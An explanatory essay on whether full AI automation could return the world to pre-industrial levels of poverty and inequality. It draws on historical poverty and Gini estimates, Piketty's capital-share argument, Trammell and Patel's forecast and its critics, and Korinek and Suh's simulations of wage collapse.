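# Could AI bring back the inequality and poverty of past centuries?

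## What the claim says, and how poor and unequal the past was

Artificial intelligence (AI) is computer technology that does tasks which otherwise need human thought, such as writing, programming or reading an X-ray. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do, using robots for physical work. This matters for incomes because most people live by working. Nearly all poor households have only one productive asset, their ability to work, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026).

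Some economists and AI researchers fear that if machines could do nearly all work, wages would collapse and income would flow to the owners of capital. Capital here means machines, buildings, chips, robots, software and everything else productive that can be owned, except people's labour. Poor countries, which have grown by selling cheap labour, might also stop catching up with rich ones. On this view, the result would be poverty and inequality of a kind not seen for centuries. Other economists answer that people will still earn money from some kinds of work, that goods will become very cheap, or that governments will redistribute the gains.

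The pessimistic forecast contains three separate claims: more people would live in absolute poverty, unable to afford food, shelter and other basic needs; gaps between rich and poor would widen within countries; and gaps would widen between countries. Writers on AI emphasise different claims. *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*, a blog post from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, covers both kinds of inequality and ranks the gap between countries as the bigger and less explored worry. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* is mainly about the gap between countries. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity*, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warn that labour-saving AI may undo the gains that lifted billions of people out of poverty.

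### The measures

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day. These are "international" dollars, adjusted for local prices so that one buys about as much in India as in the United States. A household of five that consumes $14 worth of goods a day falls below the line, and one that consumes $16 worth is above it. Mahler (2026) calls this definition austere in the World Bank publication *Extreme Poverty*, and many countries without extreme poverty have plenty of people who are poor by national standards. The Bank moved to the $3 line in June 2025. Our World in Data explains that the income estimates changed at the same time, so older poverty figures may not match newer ones.

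The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0 (all incomes are equal) to 1 (one person has everything). When incomes are equal within each of two groups, the Gini is the richer group's share of income minus its share of the population. If one of ten people gets half of all income and the other nine split the rest equally, the Gini is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. It would still be 0.4 if everybody's income rose tenfold, so it does not measure how poor anyone is. Around the year 2000, the Gini was 0.27 in Sweden, 0.40 in the United States and 0.59 in Brazil, according to *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson, 2011).

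National income divides into a labour share, which workers receive as wages, and a capital share, which goes to owners. If a bakery has $100 left after buying flour and power, and pays $60 of it in wages, its labour share is 60 percent and its capital share is 40 percent.

In a competitive market, the wage equals the worker's marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of labour. If ten pickers harvest 100 crates of apples a day and an eleventh raises the total to 106, the farmer will pay the eleventh at most the value of 6 crates. Since the pickers are interchangeable, the others will get no more than that either, even though the average is about 9.6 crates per picker. Output per worker can therefore rise while wages fall, if machines reduce the extra output from the last worker.

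Whether machines do that depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers swap capital for labour when their relative prices change. If a carpenter can use only one hammer at a time, a second hammer adds nothing and the elasticity is zero. Extra hammers sit unused and lose their value, while labour becomes scarce. A robot that drives nails by itself replaces the carpenter, so more robots always mean more nails.

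Most cases lie in between. More capital per worker raises capital's share of income if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1. Suppose capital per worker grows by 10 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, the return on each unit of capital must fall by about 17 percent relative to the wage before producers will use all the capital, so total capital income falls by about 9 percent relative to total wages. If the elasticity is 2, the return need fall by only about 5 percent relative to the wage, and total capital income grows by about 5 percent relative to total wages.

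### Poverty since 1820

Because nobody surveyed household incomes in 1820, historians reconstruct them from estimates of output per head and scattered evidence on how it was divided within countries. In the best-known attempt, *Inequality Among World Citizens* (2002), Bourguignon and Morrisson estimated that 84 percent of people lived in extreme poverty in 1820 and 66 percent in 1910. According to the summary in The Wilson Quarterly's *Is Global Inequality Rising?*, their figure for 1992 was 24 percent.

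A newer series, by Moatsos in *Global extreme poverty*, sets a separate poverty line for each country and year instead of a single worldwide one. Each line is the cost of a minimal diet plus housing, clothing and heating. He found that 76 percent of people were extremely poor in 1820 and 10 percent in 2018. The share stayed above half until the mid-1950s, took about 45 years to fall to a quarter in 2001, and halved again in only 13 more years.

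The early estimates are weak. Moatsos grades his data from 1 (official statistics) to 4 (proxies), and every region of the world gets a 4 for both 1820 and 1870. Before 1884, his poverty lines cover only 23 percent of the world's population, and he imputes the rest. Where Bourguignon and Morrisson had no evidence on a country's income distribution, they used that of a similar country. An error of ten percentage points in either 1820 figure would not be surprising, but it would still leave a large majority of people in extreme poverty.

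The share of people in extreme poverty can fall while the number stays the same or rises. Moatsos counts 757 million extremely poor people in 1820 and 764 million in 2018, almost the same number, though the world's population had grown about sevenfold. In Bourguignon and Morrisson's figures, the number rose from 887 million to 1,128 million between 1820 and 1910, while the share fell by 18 percentage points. Anyone who says that "more people" will be poor therefore has to say whether they mean the number or the share.

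Most of the fall came within living memory. Mahler puts the rate at around 60 percent in 1950, but warns that the figures for the early decades are extrapolated from later surveys. Between 1990 and 2026 the number of extremely poor people dropped from about 2.3 billion to 811 million, according to the World Bank's *Poverty*, largely through growth in East and South Asia.

Progress against extreme poverty has stopped. One person in ten is extremely poor, the same rate as in 2019. Another measure shows that 3.7 billion people live on less than $8.30 a day, and the World Bank judges that a single shock could push most of them into extreme poverty. Mahler projects that if each country stays on its current path, about 15 percent of the world's population will be extremely poor by 2050, an increase of more than 600 million people. The main reasons are that several large poor countries are making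 no progress and that population grows about five times as fast in poor countries as elsewhere. He extrapolates from past trends, so any harm from AI would be in addition to this increase.

### Inequality within and between countries

Global inequality is inequality among all the world's people, whatever country they live in. Inequality between countries is what would remain if everyone earned their country's average income. Inequality within countries is what would remain if all countries had the same average income but kept their internal gaps. By Bourguignon and Morrisson's estimates, the global Gini was 0.50 in 1820, but it would have been only 0.16 if everyone had earned their country's average income, so class mattered far more to a person's income than nationality did.

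*Global Income Inequality, 1820-2020* (Chancel and Piketty, 2021) and *The three eras of global inequality, 1820–2020* (Milanovic, 2024) have since extended the series.

| Global Gini | 1820 | About 1910 | End of 20th century | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bourguignon and Morrisson | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.66 (1992) | – |
| Milanovic | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.60 (2018) |
| Chancel and Piketty | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 (2020) |

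All three rows show a long rise in the nineteenth century, and the two that run past 1992 show a fall after 2000. Their levels differ by up to 11 points (0.11), more than the whole recent decline, which is 10 points in Milanovic's series and 5 in Chancel and Piketty's. Much of the difference comes from the top of the distribution. Milanovic's recent data come from household surveys. Chancel and Piketty add tax records, which capture high incomes better, and they count income before most taxes and transfers. Milanovic's global Gini would also be about ten points higher if he converted incomes at market exchange rates instead of adjusting for what money buys locally.

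The agreement on the nineteenth century is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all of these authors take average incomes for that period from the economist Angus Maddison. Bourguignon and Morrisson tested their results against random errors and found a margin of error of at most 2.5 points, far smaller than the estimated rise of 14 points between 1820 and 1950. But they drew the errors independently for each country, so the test could not detect a mistake shared by all of Maddison's figures.

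Chancel and Piketty tried other assumptions about inequality within countries before 1910, where the evidence is thinnest, and the global trend barely changed. The gap between countries drove that trend, as Western Europe and North America industrialised and most of Asia and Africa did not. They measure inequality by dividing the average income of the richest tenth of people by that of the poorest half. Counting only differences between countries, this ratio was below 4 in 1820, almost 16 in 1950 and over 20 in 1980. It has since fallen to slightly above 9, about its 1900 level.

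Inequality within countries rose slowly until 1910, fell sharply until 1980 as governments built welfare states and taxed high incomes, and then rose again. Since about 2010 it has stayed roughly flat, close to the level of 1910 or slightly below.

Inequality within countries, inequality between countries and extreme poverty are only loosely related, so a forecast about one doesn't apply to the others. Between 1820 and 1910, both kinds of inequality rose while the share of people in extreme poverty fell. From 1910 to 1980, inequality fell within countries and rose between them. After 1980 both trends reversed, and poverty fell faster than ever before.

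The shares of global inequality between and within countries have also changed. Chancel and Piketty calculate that differences between countries made up about 10 percent of global inequality in 1820, over 55 percent in 1980 and about 30 percent in 2020. Brookings, a research institute, also attributes more than half of today's inequality in spending to gaps within countries. If AI shifted income from workers to owners everywhere, it would add to inequality within countries, which is already the larger share.

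Axios' *Global inequality at lowest level in nearly 150 years* (2023) noted that, by Milanovic's measure, the world was more equal in 2018 than at any time in nearly 150 years, and that any further fall in the Gini depends on Africa growing much richer. China is now too rich for its growth to narrow the gaps much.

*Global Economic Inequality*, a chapter of the World Inequality Lab's World Inequality Report 2026, has the newest figures. The poorest half of the world's adults receive 8 percent of income, and the richest tenth receive 53 percent. The poorest half received 14 percent in 1820, but average income per person has grown about sixteenfold since 1800, so the average member of the poorer half now receives roughly nine times as much. Consumption looks less unequal than income because rich people save much of what they receive. Brookings estimates that the poorest half's share of spending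 was 12 percent in 2025, up from 7 percent in 2000.

Wealth is divided more unequally than income. The poorest half hold 2 percent of the world's wealth, and the richest tenth hold 75 percent. A typical holding in the poorer half is worth about €6,500, against almost €1 billion for the top 0.001 percent, who number fewer than 60,000 people, according to Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025). If income came to depend on owning capital instead of working, and nobody redistributed anything, the poorer half's 2 percent share of wealth would be a better guide to their prospects than their 8 percent share of income.

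### The ceiling on inequality in poor societies

Past societies could not be as unequal as a rich society can be, because the poor needed enough to live on. Milanovic and colleagues turned this limit into a formula. Suppose 100 people each need 10 units of income to survive, and their total income is 1,050. If 99 of them get the bare minimum, that uses 990 and leaves at most 60 for a ruler. Even if the ruler takes all of it, the Gini is only 0.047. If total income rises to 2,000 and the other 99 stay at subsistence, the ruler can take 1,010 and the Gini rises to 0.495.

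In general, let *a* be average income as a multiple of subsistence, and *e* the elite's share of the population. Everyone outside the elite, a fraction 1 − *e* of the people, lives at subsistence, so together they receive (1 − *e*)/*a* of all income. The elite gets the rest. Subtracting the elite's population share from its income share, as in the example of the ten people, gives

maximum Gini = ((*a* − 1)/*a*) × (1 − *e*)

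If the elite is tiny, the Gini can be at most 0.5 when average income is twice subsistence, and at most 0.95 when it is twenty times subsistence.

Milanovic and colleagues compared this ceiling with estimates for 28 pre-industrial societies, from the Roman Empire in the year 14 to British India in 1947. Average incomes ranged from about 1.5 to 6.8 times subsistence. Gini coefficients ranged from 0.25 in China in 1880 to 0.64 in Chile in 1861. Their average was 0.46, not far above the 0.41 of the modern countries on the same territories. But inequality in the pre-industrial societies averaged 77 percent of the maximum possible, compared with 44 percent in their modern counterparts.

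These numbers are rough. Most come from "social tables", which list classes with a guessed size and average income for each. The table for China in 1880 has only three classes. Such tables miss some of the inequality within each class. Moghul India comes out at 113 percent of its ceiling, so either the data are bad or people were starving. The extraction ratio also depends on the subsistence level, set here at $300 a year in 1990 prices.

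The arithmetic is more reliable than the data, and it applies directly to full automation, in which plentiful machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute, without human labour. Such a world could be more unequal than any past society even if no one were poorer than people were then. Everyone outside a small group of owners could live exactly as a peasant did in 1820, and the Gini coefficient would be above 0.95.

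That is already possible without AI. In 2000 a country with the world's average income had a Gini ceiling of about 0.95, while the median country's actual Gini was about 0.35. A further tenfold rise in average income would lift the ceiling only to 0.995. Rich countries stayed far below it because most people had wages and votes, and governments taxed and spent. Full automation would matter more for removing some of these restraints than for raising the ceiling.

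### What would count as "not seen for centuries"

The global series begin in 1820, so for the world as a whole "centuries" can mean two at most.

Absolute poverty in different centuries is best compared by the share of people who are poor, because the number of poor people today, 811 million, is already in the range of the estimates for 1820. A return to the 1820 rate would put 76 to 84 percent of humanity below the extreme poverty line, or 6.2 to 6.9 billion of the 8.2 billion people now alive. A return to the 1910 rate of 66 percent would mean 5.4 billion. The 15 percent that Mahler projects for 2050 would be a grave setback, but the world last had a rate that high early in this century.

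Inequality within countries is much closer to its historical peak, since the worldwide average is already near its 1910 level. For a single country to pass the historical peak, its Gini would have to exceed 0.64, the highest among the 28 pre-industrial societies. The United States, now at about 0.40, would reach 0.64 if the top 1 percent took 65 percent of all income and everyone else shared the rest equally. A rich country would need a Gini of about 0.75 to be as close to its maximum possible inequality as the average pre-industrial society was.

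The phrase does not fit inequality between countries, which was small centuries ago and widest around 1980. Poor countries would have to fall behind until Chancel and Piketty's ratio more than doubled, from 9 to above 20, for the gap between countries to exceed any on record. A return to 4, the level of 1820, would be the most equal outcome in two hundred years.

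## The case that income would go to the owners of capital

In rich countries, owners of capital have historically received between 20 and 40 percent of income. In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and economics, argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would push that share to 100 percent. They also expect inequality among the owners of capital to keep growing. Unless governments redistributed heavily, whoever was richest when full automation arrived, or their heirs, would end up owning nearly everything. They make no claim about when it would arrive.

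Trammell and Patel's essay builds on *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), in which the French economist Thomas Piketty used three centuries of data to explain how wealth becomes concentrated. They think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

### Why most economists reject Piketty's account of the past

Piketty observed that the rich save a larger part of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on what they save, so their capital grows faster. For example, the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. He thought this was because they could hire better managers and choose from more investments.

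The effect of concentrated ownership on income inequality depends on how much income the owned assets earn. Trammell and Patel point out that two private firms produce 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, but this hardly affects inequality because carrots bring in so little of the country's income. Concentrated ownership of capital therefore matters more when the capital share is larger. Piketty's argument depends on the capital share rising as owners accumulate capital, which happens only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1.

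Trammell and Patel illustrate the opposite case with a desert in which a few people own all the oases. Any one owner can earn more by digging another. But if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, the price of water will fall so far that their total income will be lower, even though they have far more water to sell, and everyone else will get cheap water. Most economists think that, in a similar way, the return on each unit of capital fell and wages rose as owners accumulated more of it, which limited the inequality that accumulation could cause.

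The capital share stayed roughly constant for centuries, which would be a strange coincidence if machines could easily replace workers. Most direct estimates also put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. Trammell and Patel add that inventors have mainly tried to save labour. In a firm with 100 workers and 1,000 robots that do the same jobs equally well, making the robots 1 percent better is worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better. If the economy had been like that firm, inventors would have concentrated on improving the machines. And if machines could already multiply without more workers to run them, each improvement in machines could have raised the growth rate permanently, but growth in the leading economies has been steady.

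Piketty had some evidence for his view. In the mid-twentieth century, Britain and France had less capital relative to income than before or since, and their capital share also dipped. With an elasticity below 1, scarce capital should have earned a larger share. Trammell and Patel think the dip may have had other causes. Governments regulated capital unusually heavily then. The wars had also destroyed many machines, so workers could make full use of each replacement, and owners could rebuild for years without pushing the return down.

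In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, Rognlie (2015) attributes much of the recent rise in the capital share to housing. He studied seven large rich economies since 1948 and measured capital income net of depreciation, the value that capital loses each year through wear and obsolescence. Housing's contribution rose from roughly 3 to 9 percent of income, while that of the rest of the private sector fell from 23 to 20 percent. Land had become scarcer and building more expensive, and the resulting scarcity of housing raised owners' earnings. In Piketty's mechanism, by contrast, capital's share rises because capital is abundant.

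Rognlie also showed that Piketty's mechanism needs machines to replace workers more easily than it first appears. Suppose accumulation lowers the yearly return on capital before depreciation from 10 percent to 9, and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. The return after depreciation then falls from 5 percent to 4, a drop of a fifth rather than a tenth. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is therefore always lower net of depreciation than gross, and the net elasticity would have to exceed 1 for Piketty's mechanism to work.

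Trammell and Patel make Piketty sound more certain than he was. In *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution*, a 2016 reply to critics, Piketty wrote that an elasticity above 1 was "not my favored interpretation" of the evidence. He put more weight on property prices and bargaining power, though he allowed that robots might matter in the future.

He also thought that wealth inequality eventually settles at some level rather than growing for ever, because large families, bad investments and extravagant heirs keep breaking up fortunes. That level is very sensitive to the gap between the return on capital, *r*, and the growth rate of the economy, *g*. In simple simulations, increasing *r* − *g* from 2 to 3 percentage points raised the share of wealth owned by the richest 1 percent from about 20–30 percent to 50–60 percent.

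In 2014 only one member of a panel of leading economists agreed that this gap was the most powerful force behind American wealth inequality since the 1970s, according to Chicago Booth's *Piketty on Inequality*. This result is weaker evidence against Piketty than it seems. The editors later added a note quoting the economist Justin Wolfers, who thought Piketty would probably have disagreed with the statement too.

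### Who owns capital today

Full automation would remove the correction that limited inequality in the past, because robots that needed no workers would stay useful as they multiplied. Their owners' share of income would rise towards 100 percent, and income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital.

Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They originally gave 0.83 for wealth, from a UBS report that has since gone offline. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets and all income came from capital, each person's income would be proportional to their wealth, so the income Gini would also be about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

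But people don't hold the same mix of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes. A cheap house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. Its value comes mainly from the building and from being near other people. Land itself may be worth little. The price of the median American house, $411,000, would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

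Company shares are more likely to gain from automation, and their ownership is much more concentrated. As of 2023, the richest 1 percent of Americans owned 54 percent of the publicly traded shares held by households. The next 9 percent owned 39 percent, the next 40 percent owned 6 percent, and the poorer half owned 1 percent. Since the richest tenth owned 93 percent, the two-group formula gives a Gini of 0.93 − 0.10 = 0.83. Counting all four groups raises it to 0.90, and the true figure is probably higher because holdings are very unequal within the top 1 percent. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares at all. Young private companies, which may gain the most from AI, have even fewer owners.

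### Whether the gaps would stop growing

Trammell and Patel write that inequality would stabilize after full automation if everyone faced the same tax rate, had no sudden gains or losses of wealth, saved the same fraction of their income, and earned the same return. All fortunes would then grow at the same rate, and the income Gini might stay at about 0.95. But they expect saving rates and returns to keep differing between people, so inequality would continue to grow.

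Two families start with $1 million each and earn 10 percent a year. One saves 90 percent of its income and the other saves 50 percent, and both reinvest continuously. Their fortunes grow at 9 and 5 percent a year, so the ratio between them grows at 4 percent and doubles about every 17 years. After a century the first family has $8.1 billion and the second has $148 million, a ratio of about 55 to 1. If the first family also earned 12 percent instead of 10, the ratio would double every 12 years. Both families are rich, so this example shows only how inequality can grow. Absolute poverty depends on what happens to people who start with nothing.

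Keeping the same share of total wealth also gets harder over time. To do so, a family must save as large a fraction of its income as owners do on average, weighted by their wealth. In the example, that average rises from 70 percent to 89 percent over a century, because the thriftier family comes to own nearly everything. If a family spends its fortune, its heirs can start again by working in an economy with wages, but without wages they could almost never recover.

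The rich can also earn higher returns than others, because some investments have fixed costs or are open only to large investors. Much growth comes from small new firms that expand very fast, usually while still private, so founders, early employees and large investors get most of the gains. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent when Trammell and Patel wrote. Economists mainly attribute the rise to intangible assets such as unpublished technology, which outsiders find hard to value.

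Today, new founders displace some of the old rich. That would stop if the entrepreneurs were AI systems that the rich owned and bequeathed. Firms would also have less reason to sell shares to the public if the public had little money to invest. Trammell and Patel concede that AI could counter this trend by valuing intangible assets or pooling small savings, but they doubt that small investors would ever earn returns as high as those of large investors.

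Inheritance would matter more than it does now. Today young people save out of their wages, and the capital they build up raises the wages of the next generation. Parents also pass on knowledge, habits and genes that help their children earn. Without wages, how rich a child became would depend only on how much wealth the parents had per child and what fraction they passed on.

Parents who knew this would have a strong reason to stop their heirs from squandering the money. Trusts already let people leave wealth to their descendants while limiting how quickly they can spend it. Charitable foundations could grow too. American law makes them spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year, but they would still grow if returns were many times higher.

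Even among people who save and earn the same on average, some would pull ahead by taking the right amount of risk. Suppose a coin toss pays $2 for every $1 staked if it lands heads and takes the stake if it lands tails. Anyone who stakes everything each time will soon be ruined. Staking a quarter of one's wealth each time, which gamblers call the Kelly rule, gives the fastest long-run growth, about 6 percent per toss. If everyone saves the same fraction and has the same investments available, people who invest roughly this way will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything.

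This is a stronger claim than Piketty's, since he expected shocks to keep wealth inequality within limits. Trammell and Patel think trusts and a more stable world could remove many of those shocks. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) illustrates the importance of such shocks. Some households in the simulation persistently earn higher returns than others, but even without new taxes the wealth Gini settles at about 0.63, below the American figure today. It settles because poorer newcomers replace people who die, and because wage earners save and buy shares. Full automation could remove the wages, and trusts could prevent much of the turnover.

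### A rising capital share need not reach 100 percent

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht replied to the essay that capital's share of income could rise without reaching 100 percent. He finds it plausible that AI will push the elasticity above 1, so that accumulation raises the capital share. But the share could rise from 30 percent to 40 or 70 and then stop. It would reach 100 percent only if workers and machines were perfect substitutes, replacing each other at a fixed rate however much of each is in use, or if capital grew without limit relative to labour.

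A larger stock of machines loses more to wear and obsolescence each year. People also prefer to consume now, so they save only if they are paid to wait, perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year. They will add capital as long as its return exceeds a hurdle equal to the depreciation rate plus this reward for waiting. The return falls as capital accumulates. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is constant and above 1, the return falls towards a floor above zero, and capital keeps growing indefinitely if that floor is higher than the hurdle.

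In the standard formula, the floor equals productivity times *a*^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)), where *σ* is the elasticity and *a*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of capital in production. If the elasticity is 2, the weight 0.4 and productivity 1, the floor is 0.4² = 0.16. With *K* units of capital per worker, the formula gives

output per worker = (0.4√*K* + 0.6)²

return on capital = 0.16 + 0.24/√*K*

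capital share = 0.4√*K* / (0.4√*K* + 0.6)

If depreciation is 5 percent a year and savers want 4 percent for waiting, capital must return more than 9 percent a year for accumulation to continue. The return never falls that low, so accumulation never stops. If capital consists of AI chips that lose 30 percent of their value a year, the required return is 34 percent. The return falls to that level when capital reaches about 1.8 units per worker. Accumulation then stops, with 47 percent of income going to capital.

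| Hurdle | Capital per worker when accumulation stops | Capital share before depreciation | Capital share after depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 1.8 | 47% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 7.1 | 64% | 22% |
| 0.18 | 144 | 89% | 64% |
| 0.09 | never stops | rises towards 100% | rises towards 100% |

The last column assumes that savers always require a 4 percent return and that depreciation makes up the rest of the hurdle rate. The net share of 9 percent is far below today's, which strengthens Albrecht's case. When chips wear out quickly, their owners spend most of their income on replacing them. As Rognlie noted, this can happen in any industry that relies on short-lived software.

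Albrecht also asks what it would mean for robots to build robots. They might replace workers more easily, get around shortages of materials and energy, make new machines cheaper, or move to wherever returns are highest. Each of these makes unlimited accumulation more likely, by keeping the return high or lowering the hurdle. But he thinks the rapid progress that would make this possible also makes last year's machines obsolete, which raises the hurdle. An AI chip might lose 5 percent of its value a year to physical wear and another 20 to 30 percent to obsolescence.

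Unlimited accumulation can also take a long time to shift most income to capital. Starting from one unit of capital per worker and a capital share of 40 percent, the share reaches 90 percent only when capital has grown 182-fold. That takes about 130 years if capital grows 4 percent a year, and 20 years if it grows 30 percent. Wages in this formula rise sixfold over that period, even though workers' share of income falls from 60 percent to 10. Albrecht stresses that society would spend a long time in this middle range, where taxing capital could reduce wages.

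### Arithmetic and assumptions

Albrecht is right that a rising share need not reach 100 percent, but some of his other claims are weaker. For example, obsolescence can't keep the hurdle high forever. Chips become obsolete because new ones offer more computing per dollar, so the same computing power keeps getting cheaper. If falling chip prices account for 25 of the 30 percentage points of yearly depreciation, the same computing power costs 42 percent as much after three years. The hurdle per unit of capital then drops from 0.34 to about 0.14, below the floor of 0.16. If progress stopped instead, chips would no longer become obsolete, and the hurdle would drop to 0.09. In this example, obsolescence only delays unlimited accumulation. But this holds only if capital as a whole gets cheaper, and buildings and power stations may not.

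Albrecht also says that perfect substitution would make labour worthless no matter how much capital there was, but the standard formula doesn't imply this. If output is 0.4 times capital plus 0.6 times labour, an extra worker always adds 0.6 to output. Labour's share of income falls towards zero only if capital keeps growing, which it would in this case because the return on capital stays at 0.4, above both hurdles.

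He calls the outcome in which labour's share vanishes a "knife-edge", meaning it requires very exact conditions, and reports that Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, reached the same conclusion. Perfect substitution does require exact conditions, because the elasticity must be infinite, but unlimited accumulation happens in the example at every hurdle below 0.16. Modest changes to the other numbers make it possible at higher hurdles too. If productivity is 2.2 instead of 1, the floor is 0.35, and accumulation never stops even with chips that lose 30 percent of their value a year.

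Krier also objects more broadly that long-term forecasts about AI depend on many assumptions, any of which could change the result, so he rarely finds them a sufficient reason to act now. Trammell and Patel's forecast requires machines that can replace nearly all work, enough land and energy to keep adding machines, lasting differences in saving, and little redistribution. Each of these conditions could hold, but it is less likely that all of them will.

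The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks the conclusion follows from the premises by "basic math". He doubts premises that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including that people will still own the capital and that governments will still respect property when some individuals own galaxies. He also thinks Albrecht misses the point, because asking how easily capital replaces labour makes little sense in a world where it already has. But Albrecht is asking a different question, whether machines that could make everything would also become plentiful, which Mowshowitz takes as given.

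The economist Garett Jones imagined capital's share of income falling to zero. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reported his suggestion in *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) that if capital perfectly replaced labour and became abundant enough, it would be free, like air. Mowshowitz replied that labour would then be free too. He is right, because perfect substitutes must have proportional prices. Any remaining income would then go to the owners of something still scarce, such as land.

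Inequality could reach record levels even if the capital share stopped well short of 100 percent. If the people with the highest wages also owned the most capital, the income Gini would be the average of the Ginis for wages and capital income, weighted by their shares of income. If those Ginis were 0.4 for wages and 0.9 for capital income, a net capital share of 70 percent would give an income Gini of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. This estimate is too high, because many people with high wages own little capital and because capital income includes housing. The same calculation with a capital share of 30 percent gives 0.55, but the actual US figure is 0.42. Even after subtracting an error of that size, a net share of 70 percent would put the United States at about South Africa's record.

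Trammell returned to the subject in March 2026 in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, published by Forethought. He doesn't mention Albrecht, but he agrees that labour's share might not fall to zero. But he thinks the consequences for inequality would be much the same if, for instance, it settled below 5 percent or a few star entertainers earned nearly all the wages.

Trammell's larger concession is that labour's share could rise towards 100 percent, even if robots could build more robots without limit, if people tired of what machines make and spent their extra money on things that need a human, such as concerts. He expects labour's share to fall anyway, because AI would keep inventing new things for people to want. That is a forecast about people's tastes, and neither his formulas nor Albrecht's can settle it.

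## The case that wages would fall

The average wage is output per worker multiplied by labour's share of that output, so workers can get richer while their share shrinks. Anyone who predicts falling wages has to explain why labour's share would fall faster than output per worker rises.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh explain how wages could fall. Anton Korinek, an economist, also warned with Stiglitz that labour-saving AI may undo past gains against poverty.

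### How workers could stop being scarce

Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine would need to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a certain level of difficulty, which rises as AI improves. In the tasks machines can do, one unit of capital replaces one unit of labour. But the economy needs all the tasks, so a shortage of work on any of them limits total output.

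Imagine an economy with eleven equally important tasks, one worker and ten machines. If machines can do five tasks, each of those five gets two machines, and the worker divides her day among the other six. Her time limits what the economy can produce, so it is very valuable. If machines can do ten tasks, each gets one machine and the last task gets the worker. Every task now gets the same amount of work, so another worker would add no more than another machine.

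In general, labour stops being scarce when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

(*K*/*L*) / (1 + *K*/*L*)

where *K*/*L* is the amount of capital per worker. The threshold is 50 percent if capital and labour are equal, 91 percent if there is ten times as much capital, and 99 percent if there is a hundred times as much. It doesn't depend on how badly a shortage in one task holds back the others. Past the threshold, a worker earns exactly what a unit of capital earns.

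Before that point, automation has two effects on wages. Plentiful machines take over work that was limited by a shortage of people, which raises output and makes people's time more valuable. But the people who used to do that work move to the remaining tasks and compete with the workers already there. The first effect is larger at the start, but the second becomes larger near the end, when there are few tasks left to move to.

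Korinek and Suh illustrate this with ten times as much capital as labour and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of only 0.2. Their formula gives these results, with output and the wage both set to 1 before any automation:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
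| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages climb almost sevenfold and then fall by about 85 percent. The whole fall comes as the share of tasks that machines can do rises from about 82 to 91 percent. Output keeps rising throughout, so neither a long run of rising wages nor healthy growth would rule out a wage collapse.

### The race between automation and investment

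The table holds the amount of capital fixed, but people would build more machines if machines could do more. Each new machine raises the threshold. So wages depend on how fast automation approaches the threshold compared with how fast investment raises it.

Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race. All four start with machines able to do 61 percent of tasks and workers receiving about two-thirds of income.

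| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Steady automation: the tasks left to people shrink by 1 percent a year, but some always remain | Wages and output both grow by about 2 percent a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything, and stay flat while output grows by 18 percent a year |
| AGI in 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years, and fast growth starts earlier |
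| A burst of automation, after which some tasks remain for people, for example because of laws or customs | Wages collapse, then start to grow again around year 9 |

In the last scenario, automation slows enough for investment to catch up. Once there are enough machines for the tasks they can do, people are again the bottleneck in the remaining tasks.

Faster automation can speed up wage growth, but only up to a point. With the numbers Korinek and Suh use, capital can grow by at most 18 percent a year in the long run. If the tasks left to people shrink by 1 percent a year, wages grow by 2 percent a year. Wages grow fastest, at 18 percent, if those tasks shrink by 9 percent. If the tasks shrink by 15 percent, wage growth drops to 6 percent, and if they shrink by more than 18 percent, wages collapse.

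A government could therefore prevent the collapse by slowing automation. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest wage growth would not restrict automation for about 14 years and would then slow it. Wages would keep growing, but the country would eventually give up almost all the output that full automation could have produced.

Nobody can measure the share of tasks that machines can do, so it is hard to say how close real economies are to the peak in wages. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages would already be just past the peak if capital stayed fixed, since the peak comes when machines can do 58 percent of tasks. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) uses a different model and reaches the opposite conclusion. It estimates that the labour share in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries is above the level that would maximise wages, so more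 automation should raise wages.

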